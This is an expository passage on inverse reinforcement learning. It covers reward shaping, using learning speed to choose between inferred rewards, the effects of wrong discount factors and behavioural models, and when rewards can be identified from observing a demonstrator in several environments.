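Singh and colleagues simulated an animal that lives on a 6-by-6 grid for 75,000 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the animal is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. They trained Q-learners on 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. Every reward that did better than the best hunger-only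 reward penalized thirst.

An observer who judged candidate rewards by how well they trained this learner would conclude that the animal dislikes thirst in itself. If the animal's built-in reward came from the same kind of search, he would be right about that reward. But he would be wrong to conclude that avoiding thirst was part of the search's purpose, because fitness counted only hunger. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), which builds on the same framework, adds a learned reward to the task's own and adjusts the learned reward to improve performance on the task, without requiring the optimal policy to stay the same. Optimising for training performance can therefore produce a reward outside the original ambiguity class.

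### Searching for the fastest version of an inferred reward

Ng and Russell raised a related question for IRL in 2000. As Sapora and colleagues quote them, they observed that shaping can make a problem dramatically easier to learn and asked whether IRL algorithms could recover "easy" rewards. In asking this, they assumed that the easy and hard rewards have the same optimal policies, and they did not suggest that the easy one is more likely to be the demonstrator's.

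Sapora and colleagues answer this question with an evolutionary search. Their method, EvIL, infers a reward, then holds it fixed while searching for a potential that speeds up training. Each generation makes 64 randomly altered copies of the current potential and trains a new agent with each. A copy's fitness is the area under its agent's learning curve, which tracks the return the agent collects during training. The search then moves the potential towards the copies with larger areas. It runs for 300 generations, or 19,200 shortened training runs. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that the search would usually use more resources than it saves, unless it can run in a simulator that needs little compute.

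Agents trained with the evolved potential learned much faster than agents trained on the same inferred reward without it. None of the searches had converged after 300 generations, so further gains were possible. On a 5-by-5 grid, where the exact answer is easy to compute, the evolved potential recovered the optimal value function. Selecting only for learning speed therefore produced the solution to the planning problem, which is direct evidence for the general argument.

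In larger tasks, the optimal values are harder to obtain, and approximating them can slow learning. Sapora and colleagues also shaped the inferred reward with the value function that the expert had learned during its own training. This helped in Ant but slowed learning in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suspect that the estimates are accurate only in states that a strong agent visits, while a beginner spends most of its time elsewhere. So a candidate that contains a lot of information about the solution can still rank low on learning speed if that information is wrong in the states where learning begins.

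Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, come close to using speed as a rule for choosing between inferred rewards. They start from one reward that explains the behaviour and look for the shaped version that requires the least planning. Their measure is a bound on planning depth that correlates well with the amount of experience modern learners need. The potential that minimises it is

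Φ(s) = ½ [ max over a of Q_rand(s, a) + V*(s) ]

where Q_rand(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then moving at random. In the corridor with reward A, this potential leads to payments of about 0.04, 0.08, 0.13 and 0 for going right from cells 1 to 4, and −0.05, −0.15, −0.21 and −0.31 for going left. One sweep is again enough.

Cooke and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with a neural-network version of Q-learning, averaging over 500 random seeds. The learner picked up the optimal behaviour faster from the shaped reward than from the original. With a reward inferred by maximum-entropy IRL, it got stuck in one state and never reached the goal, even though that reward has the same optimal policy.

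They aim to save computation, because many IRL algorithms have to solve a new learning problem for every reward they try. Choosing the equivalent reward that is fastest to learn from is sensible for this purpose, but they do not claim it identifies the demonstrator's motive. They also point out that knowing V* makes the learning problem trivial, since an agent could move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

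### When speed can break a tie

Speed can still be a legitimate tie-breaker if the investigator states the assumption behind it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate R after observing the behaviour is proportional to

P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Within an ambiguity class, the first factor is the same for every candidate, so only the prior P(R) can separate them. An investigator might choose a prior proportional to exp(−cT), where T is the time the learner needs and c sets how strongly the prior favors rewards that are learned quickly. With c = 0.5 and T measured in sweeps, B and C are each about 4.5 times as probable as A. This ratio comes from the prior, so more demonstrations would not change it.

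Such a prior is most plausible when the process that produced the demonstrator's reward also selected for fast learning. Evolution may have done this for animals, as the thirst example suggests, and an engineer may have shaped an artificial agent's reward to shorten its training. B could then be the demonstrator's actual reward. But neither process makes C likely. An engineer who already knew the right button for every cell would have little reason to train an agent, and evolution has to provide rewards that work in many places. Singh and colleagues averaged fitness over environments with food and water in different corners, so a reward that encoded the route through one of them would have done badly in the others. A prior based on selection should therefore average learning time over the environments where selection took place.

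Another defence is for the investigator to list the possible goals before seeing any training results and write them all in the same form, such as 1 for reaching a named place and 0 otherwise, with no rewards for individual actions and no shaping. This excludes C, and B cannot win merely because it is an easier-to-learn version of A's goal. *Tiered Reward* (2022) describes a class of reward structures that do not depend on the environment and led to fast learning in its experiments. These could serve as the common form if goals with a single reward are too hard to learn.

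The remaining ranking is still biased towards nearer goals. Suppose a recording ends after showing the demonstrator walk from cell 1 to cell 4. Both "reach cell 4" and "reach cell 5" explain this behaviour. With a reward of 1 for arrival, a learner needs three sweeps to prefer moving right in cells 1 to 3 under the first goal and four under the second, so ranking by speed favours the first. This is reasonable if the person recording stopped when the demonstrator had finished, but not if the camera covers only the first four cells.

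Learning time can provide evidence if someone recorded how the demonstrator learned. If a mouse took 40 runs to master a maze, and a similar learner needs about 40 runs with one candidate reward and four with another, the first candidate fits better. The investigator then looks for the learning time closest to the mouse's, not the shortest, and the result depends on how closely the second learner resembles the mouse.

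## Choosing a second learner that resembles the demonstrator

A mouse's learning time helps in choosing between rewards only if the second learner learns roughly as the mouse does. Whether a second learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour at all also depends on how similar the two are, because behaviour reflects an agent's patience, its beliefs about its surroundings and the mistakes it tends to make, as well as its reward. Retraining therefore tests the reward and the learner together, and the correct reward can fail because the investigator chose the wrong learner.

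### The right reward with the wrong discount

Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.7 can take a prize worth 10 now or wait three steps for one worth 25. Waiting is worth 25 × 0.343 = 8.6, so it takes the 10. The investigator doesn't know the demonstrator's discount factor and trains a second learner on the true reward with a discount factor of 0.95. For this learner, waiting is worth 25 × 0.857 = 21.4, so it waits. The true reward fails the test because the second learner's choice differs from the demonstrator's.

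A false reward that values the later prize at 8 passes, because the learner then values waiting at only 6.9. Any value below 11.7 has the same effect. More seeds or longer training would not help, since the learner has correctly solved the problem that the investigator gave it. The range of candidates that pass depends on the learner's discount factor:

| Learner's discount factor | Candidates that pass: later prize worth less than |
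|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.7 (the demonstrator's) | 29.2 |
| 0.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 11.7 |

If the second learner is less patient than the demonstrator, too many candidate rewards pass the test. With a discount factor of 0.5, the learner takes the 10 even if the later prize is worth 50, although the demonstrator would wait for a prize that large.

The error is harder to notice if the IRL method also assumed a discount factor of 0.95. The method would then return only candidates below 11.7, and all of them would pass. The investigator would see consistent results, even though the method had excluded the true reward from the start. The mistake matters if someone later offers both prizes immediately. The demonstrator would take the prize worth 25, but someone using a candidate reward of 8 for that prize would predict that the demonstrator would take the one worth 10.

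Even with the correct discount factor, ranking candidate rewards by how quickly the second learner learns favours false candidates here. The two options differ in value by only 1.4 under the true reward, but by 10 under a candidate that makes the later prize worthless. A learner with noisy estimates will therefore usually need less training to learn to take the 10 under the false candidate.

Some demonstrators don't match any fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate point to extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so that value falls steeply over the first few steps and more slowly after that. Suppose a person divides the value of a prize by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives. A prize of 25 three steps away is worth 6.25 to her, so she takes an immediate 10 instead. If both prizes are ten steps further away, the 10 is worth 0.91 and the 25 is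 worth 1.79, so she prefers to wait for the 25. A learner with a fixed discount factor γ, even if trained on her true reward, gets one of these choices wrong for every γ, because the ten-step delay multiplies both values by γ¹⁰ and so doesn't change which prize it prefers.

### Which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model an IRL method can tolerate. The method assumes a model f, but the behaviour actually comes from a different process g. If the true reward is R*, the method sees g(R*) and returns some reward R_H that would explain it under the assumed model:

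f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumed model is robust to the error if R_H is always equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can explain everything g produces and would lead to an equivalent reward if f were correct. The results assume unlimited data and finitely many states and actions.

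| Model the method assumes | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking all optimal actions | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong noise level β | Any process that takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong weight on randomness | Includes a wrong weight; the full condition has no simple description |

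A wrong noise level is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect any comparison between policies.

Assuming the wrong pattern of mistakes does more damage. For example, suppose a demonstrator has reward A, the bonus for reaching the exit of the five-cell corridor, and presses the wrong button one time in ten in every cell. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 must attribute these equal error rates to equal losses. Up to shaping, it returns a reward of 0 for pressing right and −2.2 for pressing left, which is reward C on a larger scale. This reward has the correct optimal policy, as the theorem guarantees, but it omits the bonus for reaching the exit. The retraining test doesn't detect the error, because a learner trained on this reward also walks to the exit.

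The guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply to the traveller who takes the direct train because she sometimes misses connections. She most often chooses a route that wouldn't be best if she never missed a connection, so a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality can infer the wrong preference.

The optimality model assumes that every action the demonstrator takes is optimal, so it allows for no error. Any process that produces a different set of actions in some state therefore changes which actions count as optimal.

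### Why a small error can reverse the behaviour

The table assumes that the method has the right discount factor and dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in either can be serious. Their theorem on discounting applies to any behavioural model that cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one, whatever discount factor is later used with it. The only condition on the environment is that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

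The theorem on dynamics applies to models that cannot distinguish between rewards differing by S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Any error in the assumed dynamics removes the guarantee. All three models in the table meet the conditions of both theorems.

The argument for the discount factor concerns γ₃, the value at which someone will use the reward. Because the demonstrator's discount factor differs from the assumed one, γ₃ must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the demonstrator's, two possible true rewards lead to the same behaviour but have different optimal policies at γ₃, and the behaviour is not enough to determine which one the method should return. If it differs from the assumed one, the method's ambiguity class contains rewards with different optimal policies at γ₃.

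A little algebra shows why the size of the error offers no protection. Suppose a reward contains shaping at discount factor γ, and a learner with discount factor γ + ε trains on it. The shaping term can be rewritten as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [(γ + ε)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − εΦ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for this learner, so it has no effect on the optimal policy. The remainder, −εΦ(s′), rewards the learner for entering certain states and can change the optimal policy. Since Φ can be as large as we like, this reward can be large even when ε is tiny.

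Suppose reward A in the corridor is shaped with Φ = −1000 in cells 1 to 4 and 0 at the exit, using a discount factor of 0.9. Every step that stays in the corridor then gives a reward of 100, and the step into the exit gives 1001. A demonstrator with this reward and a discount factor of 0.9 values leaving from cell 4 at 1001 and staying forever at 1000, so it leaves. A second learner with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.91 values staying at 1111, so it never leaves and fails to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

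Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose the last step of the corridor succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a candidate gives −1000 for reaching the exit and 4004 for slipping. The expected reward for trying the step is 0.8, the same as under reward A. If the step succeeds 81 per cent of the time in the second learner's simulator, the expected reward falls to about −49, and the learner avoids the exit.

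These are worst cases, and they need large positive and negative rewards that almost cancel. A learner trained on reward A goes right with either discount factor. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how large the errors are in practice. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Making the second learner more realistic is therefore worthwhile, even if it will never match the demonstrator exactly. An investigator can also retrain on each candidate with several nearby discount factors. If the result changes between 0.90 and 0.91, a pass or failure is weak evidence about the candidate unless the investigator knows the demonstrator's discount factor that precisely.

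### Inferring the planner as well as the reward

We cannot avoid these assumptions by inferring both what the demonstrator wants and how it makes decisions from the same behaviour, because that inference requires further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

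Every policy π is compatible with every reward, because some planner returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't narrow down the reward. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because π already includes what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

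For the agent that always goes right in the corridor, three strange explanations are easy to construct:

- A reward-blind planner goes right whatever it wants, and the reward is zero.
- A greedy planner always takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left. The planner makes no mistakes by the standard of this reward.
- An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left.

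The second reward is reward C with 1 added to every value. This doesn't change what the greedy planner does, but a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would pace in the corridor forever to keep collecting reward. So even this reward, which only labels the demonstrator's actions as correct, passes or fails depending on the learner.

A common way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that explains the behaviour. A few short operations turn the policy into any of the three strange pairs, so these pairs are at most slightly more complex than the policy. They are therefore among the simplest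 explanations of any behaviour.

This argument assumes a programming language in which those operations take little code to write. Someone could design a language that makes the true pair the simplest by giving it a one-character code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the strange pairs. In one of their examples, anchoring bias, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to specify how much of each price is bias, and a record of the prices doesn't contain that information. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and even the same person judges it differently on different occasions.

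The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, an anti-rational version of p with the reward −R explains it too, and the two minus signs add almost no code. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

Poker gives a more natural example of opposite rewards. Alice has a strong hand but calls against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could tell which if we could read her algorithm, because she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But we would first have to know what the variables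 in her algorithm, or the states of her brain, represent.

### Learning speed as a preference for simplicity

The speed test also prefers some explanations to others that fit equally well, so it may have the same weakness. Training an ordinary learner excludes two of the strange explanations, because the zero reward gives the learner no reason to go right and a reward for pressing left makes it go left. But the investigator excludes them before measuring any speed, by choosing a learner that pursues reward competently. Armstrong and Mindermann call this choice a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the person's rationality or goals that observation cannot supply.

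Judging rewards by how quickly the second learner acquires the behaviour most favours the remaining explanation, a reward for doing what the demonstrator did. Letting the investigator choose the fastest combination of reward and learner would make this problem worse, because a learner with the behaviour already built in needs no training.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider complexity measures that include running time. One adds the pair's running time to the length of its program, and another adds the logarithm of the running time. The reward-blind planner remains among the simplest explanations under both, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two strange pairs also remain near the minimum complexity if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner can then detect that this program only checks actions against the policy, and can run the policy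 directly.

These results don't automatically apply to the speed test. Running time counts the operations a computer needs to produce an action, while the speed test counts how much experience a learner needs and ignores the length of the description. The main conclusion still holds for the speed test, because a learner rewarded for following a policy learns it in one sweep, whatever the policy is. This argument is simpler and doesn't depend on a programming language or on the conjecture about sensible explanations.

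### Using tasks with known rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with enough data, could determine the rest and so make it possible to infer preferences. One source of such information is behaviour on tasks where the investigator already knows the reward.

For example, the investigator can offer the demonstrator with two prizes a choice between 10 now and various known prizes three steps later. If it refuses 29 but waits for 30, the cube of its discount factor lies between 10/30 and 10/29, so the discount factor is between 0.693 and 0.701. The investigator can then use a second learner with a discount factor of 0.7 on tasks where the reward is unknown. This assumes that the demonstrator values the prizes as the investigator thinks it does and is equally patient in both kinds of task.

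*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that used known rewards to estimate a demonstrator's noise level or its beliefs about the dynamics. Shah and colleagues (2019) went further and learned the planner itself, by training a neural network to predict policies from known rewards. To interpret a new policy, they adjusted the reward until the network's prediction matched that policy. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the behavioural model separately poses significant practical challenges. Schwarzer and colleagues report that nobody has extended the method beyond small environments whose states can all be listed in a table.

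Supervised Reward Inference does without an explicit planner. It trains one network, f, to summarise a set of recorded runs, and another, g, to predict the reward of any state from that summary. With a squared error, the training minimises

E[(g(S, f(runs)) − R(S))²]

where S is a random state and R is the known reward for the task. The states with known rewards don't have to appear in the recorded runs, so they can cover places that a second learner might visit but the demonstrator did not.

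Schwarzer and colleagues trained policies on the inferred rewards and scored those policies by the true rewards. Their method came close to the best possible performance on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The pick-and-place policies needed an exceptionally accurate reward, so a small error in the inferred reward can make it fail a retraining test on such a task.

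They also prove that, with enough training data, the method reaches the best possible guess given the behaviour. That guess still depends on how common each reward was in the training tasks. If half the corridor training tasks used reward A and half used reward C, and the demonstrators behaved identically, the method would predict the average of the two. A learner trained on this average would go right, but none of the demonstrators had that reward.

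The guarantee also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. Laboratory tasks with assigned goals provide known rewards, but people may plan differently when they pursue their own goals. Using known rewards therefore replaces an assumption about how people plan with one about how similarly they plan across tasks, which is easier to check. The investigator can hold back some tasks with known rewards, preferably ones unlike the rest, and test whether the method recovers their rewards.

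### Watching the demonstrator learn

Learning curves are more useful as evidence when they come from the demonstrator. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give a procedure that trains a simulated learner for each candidate reward on the demonstrator's own experience:

1. Start each simulated learner with a table of zeros.
2. Calculate how likely it was to take the actions in the demonstrator's first recorded run, and update the probability of its candidate accordingly.
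3. Work out what the candidate would have paid on that run, and let the simulated learner update its table from those payments.
4. Repeat for the next run.

A candidate reward gains the most support when its learner changes in the same way as the demonstrator. The learner's speed doesn't matter in itself.

Giles and Chan illustrate this with two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If they are switched half the time, the buttons are equally good, and the choices of someone who already knows this don't reveal which fruit she prefers. The choices of someone still learning do, because she reacts to what she gets. Suppose her preferred fruit is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and she estimates a button's worth from her first result. With β = 1, she presses the same button again 73 per cent of the time after getting the fruit she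 prefers and 27 per cent of the time after getting the other. Repeating a choice that gave an apple is therefore 2.7 times as likely if she prefers apples as if she prefers bananas.

Observing a demonstrator while it learns can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour once it is practised. In one experiment, Giles and Chan used four shaped rewards that all led a practised demonstrator to behave identically. Observing that demonstrator for 500 runs provided no information about which reward it had. With a learning demonstrator and β = 5, the probability of the true reward rose from 0.25 to almost 1.

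In the corridor, a Q-learner whose Q-values start at zero doesn't change its behaviour under reward A until it first reaches the exit. Under reward B, it becomes less likely to press left immediately after first trying it. The first run can therefore help distinguish the two rewards, but only if we know the learner's starting Q-values, since different starting values can cancel the effect of the shaping.

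Giles and Chan also simulated a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4 per cent. A learning demonstrator was more informative than a practised one when both made many mistakes (β = 2), but less informative when they made few (β = 10). If the observer treated a learning demonstrator as practised, or the reverse, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4 per cent after 181 runs. Assuming the wrong learning rule was less harmful. When the demonstrator used an even mix of two rules, the probability of the true reward reached at least 20 per cent for most of the mixes the observer could assume. These were all simulations, and the observer knew the noise level, so the results don't show how well the method works for people. They do support the common approach of letting people practise before recording them, if the observer will assume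 their behaviour is stable.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use successive changes in a demonstrator's policy more directly. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner adjusts the parameters θ of its policy in the direction that most increases its expected return:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t G_t ω

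Here ω contains the unknown weights, α_t is the step size, and G_t describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total of each feature. The observer uses ordinary least squares to look for the weights that best explain the recorded changes.

Suppose a driver is learning a new circuit. Increasing her speed by one unit adds 2 to expected progress and 1 to expected danger, while increasing her caution by one unit subtracts 1 from progress and 3 from danger. After one lap, her speed is unchanged and her caution has risen by 5. If the step size is 1, her weights on progress (ω₁) and danger (ω₂) satisfy 2ω₁ + ω₂ = 0 and −ω₁ − 3ω₂ = 5, so ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = −2. If the step size is unknown, we can infer only the ratio between the weights.

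This method cannot distinguish reward A from reward B because they differ only by shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount and so leaves the direction of fastest increase in return unchanged. A demonstrator that follows this direction exactly learns the same way from both rewards. Observing a demonstrator's learning can reduce the ambiguity, but how much depends on how the demonstrator learns.

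In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies and G_t from recorded runs. Ramponi and colleagues prove that observing more learning steps reduces only part of the resulting error, while more runs from each policy reduce the whole error. In their tests on a grid with four kinds of learner, including Q-learning, the method recovered the reward weights even from learners that did not follow the assumed rule. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that the learner's policy improves with every update, failed on one of the four and needed more learning steps on two others.

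Ramponi and colleagues then inferred rewards from learners in the simulated robot tasks Reacher and Hopper, and trained new agents on those rewards. They report that the method found a good reward in both tasks, but learning from it was slower in Reacher. That would lower the reward's score on a speed test, even though the reward was inferred from how the demonstrator had learned.

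## Testing the reward in a changed environment

Suppose someone swaps the two buttons in the corridor, so that pressing right moves the agent one cell left and pressing left moves it one cell right. The exit stays in cell 5. A new learner trained on reward A, which gives 1 for reaching the exit, learns to press left and reaches the exit. A learner trained on B does the same, as long as the investigator uses the shaping formula to compute B from each move. But a learner trained on C, which penalises the left button, learns to press right and ends up against the wall in cell 1.

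The result for B depends on how the investigator stores the reward. In a table with one number for each cell and button, B's penalties for pressing left are based on where the buttons led before the swap. The table still penalises the left button after the swap, so the learner walks to the far wall, as it does with C.

Storing A as a table causes a different failure. The table gives 1 for pressing right in cell 4, because that press used to lead to the exit. After the swap, pressing right takes the agent back to cell 3, and the agent can return to cell 4 and collect the 1 again. The learner therefore moves between the two cells forever, because doing so is worth 5.26 from cell 4 and leaving is worth nothing. A transfer test can reject a correct goal just because the investigator stored it in the wrong form.

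### Moving the learner and moving the demonstrator

Training the second learner in the swapped corridor shows that A and C predict different behaviour there, but not which prediction is right. The demonstrator was recorded only in the original corridor, where both rewards explain its behaviour. An investigator who prefers A because the learner trained on A reaches the exit is assuming that the demonstrator was trying to reach the exit.

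To get new evidence, the investigator has to observe the demonstrator in the swapped corridor too. If it walks out, C is wrong, and if it ends up against the far wall, A and B are wrong. The demonstrator first needs time to learn the new controls, or a habit of pressing right could look like a dislike of the left button.

If the investigator computes both A and B from the agent's moves, no change to the corridor can distinguish A from B, because shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

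Moving only the learner is still useful for testing an IRL method on a benchmark, where the experimenter can score the new policy with the true reward. The experimenter should also retrain in the original environment as a control, because a failure in the changed environment may not be due to the change. The adversarial rewards that EvIL repaired failed in the original environment too.

### Adversarial IRL and state-only rewards

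An early attempt to learn rewards that survive a change of dynamics was adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the learner:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's policy, and f is the function the method learns. If f can be any function of the state and action, it is the log-policy reward at the optimum. Fu and colleagues found several cases where agents trained on this reward in a changed environment mimicked the old policy.

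Their solution was to split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs the shaping, and the investigator keeps only g as the reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals the optimal values up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues learned rewards in one environment and used them to train new policies in another with significantly different dynamics. Policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal or nearly optimal, while methods that ignored shaping failed. In a later study, Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in a maze and trained policies on rewards learned before the change. Policies trained on state-only AIRL rewards did somewhat better than those trained on AIRL rewards that also depended on actions, but far worse than those trained on the true reward.

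*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that AIRL assumes the true reward is state-only. This assumption rules out C without any evidence from the demonstrator. In the corridor, a state-only reward can perfectly fit a noisy demonstrator that merely dislikes the left button, because the button and the direction of travel always go together before the swap. The fitted reward predicts that the demonstrator will walk to the exit after the swap, but it will actually walk to the far wall.

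Even when the true reward is state-only, the inferred one may not transfer. Suppose an agent on a chessboard has to move to an adjacent square, horizontally or vertically, at every step, so it always alternates between black and white. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward on black squares and −10 on white ones doesn't change its behaviour, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If a new rule allows it to stand still, a learner trained on the altered reward may stay on a black square forever.

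Fu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the dynamics, but Cao and colleagues point out that it leaves the role of the actions unclear and is too weak on some readings. They give a corrected condition for deterministic moves. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from some common state, and chains of these links must connect all the states. The corridor meets this condition. The chessboard fails it because every square leads only to squares of the other colour, so links only join squares of the same colour.

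### What a second environment adds

A noisy demonstrator's behaviour in one environment leaves one number v(s) undetermined for each state. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under a second set of dynamics or another discount factor can determine these numbers up to a constant. The two environments have to differ in the right way, and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for this that is easier to check.

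An agent in a world of two rooms has two buttons, X and Y. In the first environment, X keeps it in the same room and Y takes it to the other one. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. The discount factor is 0.9 in both environments. In the first, an observer cannot detect a change to the reward of the form v(s) − 0.9v(s′), where s is the current room, s′ is the next room, and v assigns a number to each room. In the second, an observer cannot detect a change of the same form that uses another pair of numbers, w₁ and w₂, for the two rooms.

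| Press | Undetectable change, first environment | Undetectable change, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| X in room 1 | 0.1v₁ | w₁ − 0.9w₂ |
| Y in room 1 | v₁ − 0.9v₂ | 0.1w₁ |
| X in room 2 | 0.1v₂ | w₂ − 0.9w₁ |
| Y in room 2 | v₂ − 0.9v₁ | 0.1w₂ |

A change is undetectable in both environments only if the two entries in every row are equal. Subtracting the second row from the first gives v₂ − v₁ = w₁ − w₂. Subtracting the third row from the first gives 0.1(v₁ − v₂) = 1.9(w₁ − w₂). Together, these equations imply that v₁ = v₂ and w₁ = w₂, in which case the change adds the same constant to every reward. The two environments together therefore determine the reward up to an added constant.

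The rank condition expresses this calculation in matrix form. We put the coefficients of v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂ in the four columns of a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent columns. Rolland and colleagues prove that, with n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. This example has two states and a rank of 3, so the condition holds. If the second environment were a copy of the first, the rank would be 2.

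We can apply the same method to the corridor. Suppose a noisy, entropy-regularised demonstrator has reward A, and we observe it with both arrangements of the buttons. Only one table of rewards for cells and buttons explains both sets of choices, and it gives −0.111 for every press. Since the presses are all rewarded equally, the agent can improve its total only by leaving. This result excludes C and the old log-policy reward.

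The theorem requires the reward for each state and action to be the same in both environments. A and B don't meet this requirement when the investigator computes them from moves, because swapping the buttons changes which press earns which reward. The table with −0.111 everywhere is a shaped version of both. The result is unique partly because the theorem covers only rewards of this form, so the result doesn't show whether the demonstrator experiences a bonus at the exit or a cost for each step.

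Observing the demonstrator under two discount factors can replace observing it under two sets of dynamics. In the two-room example, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 also identify the reward up to a constant. Investigators can't easily change how patient a demonstrator is, but they can end each run at random with a known probability. If the end is worth nothing to the demonstrator, a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81.

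### What more environments cannot identify

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified no matter how many environments the investigator uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. An agent that gets an extra reward of 5 on sunny days behaves exactly like one that does not care about the weather, since neither can make the sun shine. The difference would matter if the agent could move to a sunnier place.

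Predicting behaviour in a third environment may still be possible. According to Rolland and colleagues, every reward that fits the first two environments leads to an optimal policy in the third exactly when observing a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward further.

They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Observing demonstrators under four wind distributions did not identify the reward, and adding more demonstrators did not help. But a policy trained on the inferred reward was still optimal under a new wind distribution. In a model of company investment with random productivity, the reward was not identified either, because the matrix had a rank of 552 and identification required 799. But observing firms at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict their behaviour at 0.6.

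Restricting the candidate rewards can also help. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the company's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they could identify the weights exactly. This approach requires knowing the right three quantities in advance.

### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and still provide almost no information.

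Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, one of which has a reward of 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect which state it moves to. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But the negative of the true reward also explains the behaviour almost perfectly, because the agent has so little influence that its preferences barely affect what it does. In a third environment, where the agent has more control, a learner trained on the negative reward loses about 4.8 in value under the true reward, where a reward of 1 at every step would total 10.

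They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of undetectable changes are. Both sets always contain the constant rewards, so the informative angle is the one between the remaining directions. The table below gives this angle for the two-room example. A small error in the observer's estimates produces an error in the inferred reward that is larger by a factor of roughly 1 divided by the sine of the angle.

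| Second environment | Angle | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons swapped | 84° | 1.0 |
| Discount factor 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 15° | 3.8 |
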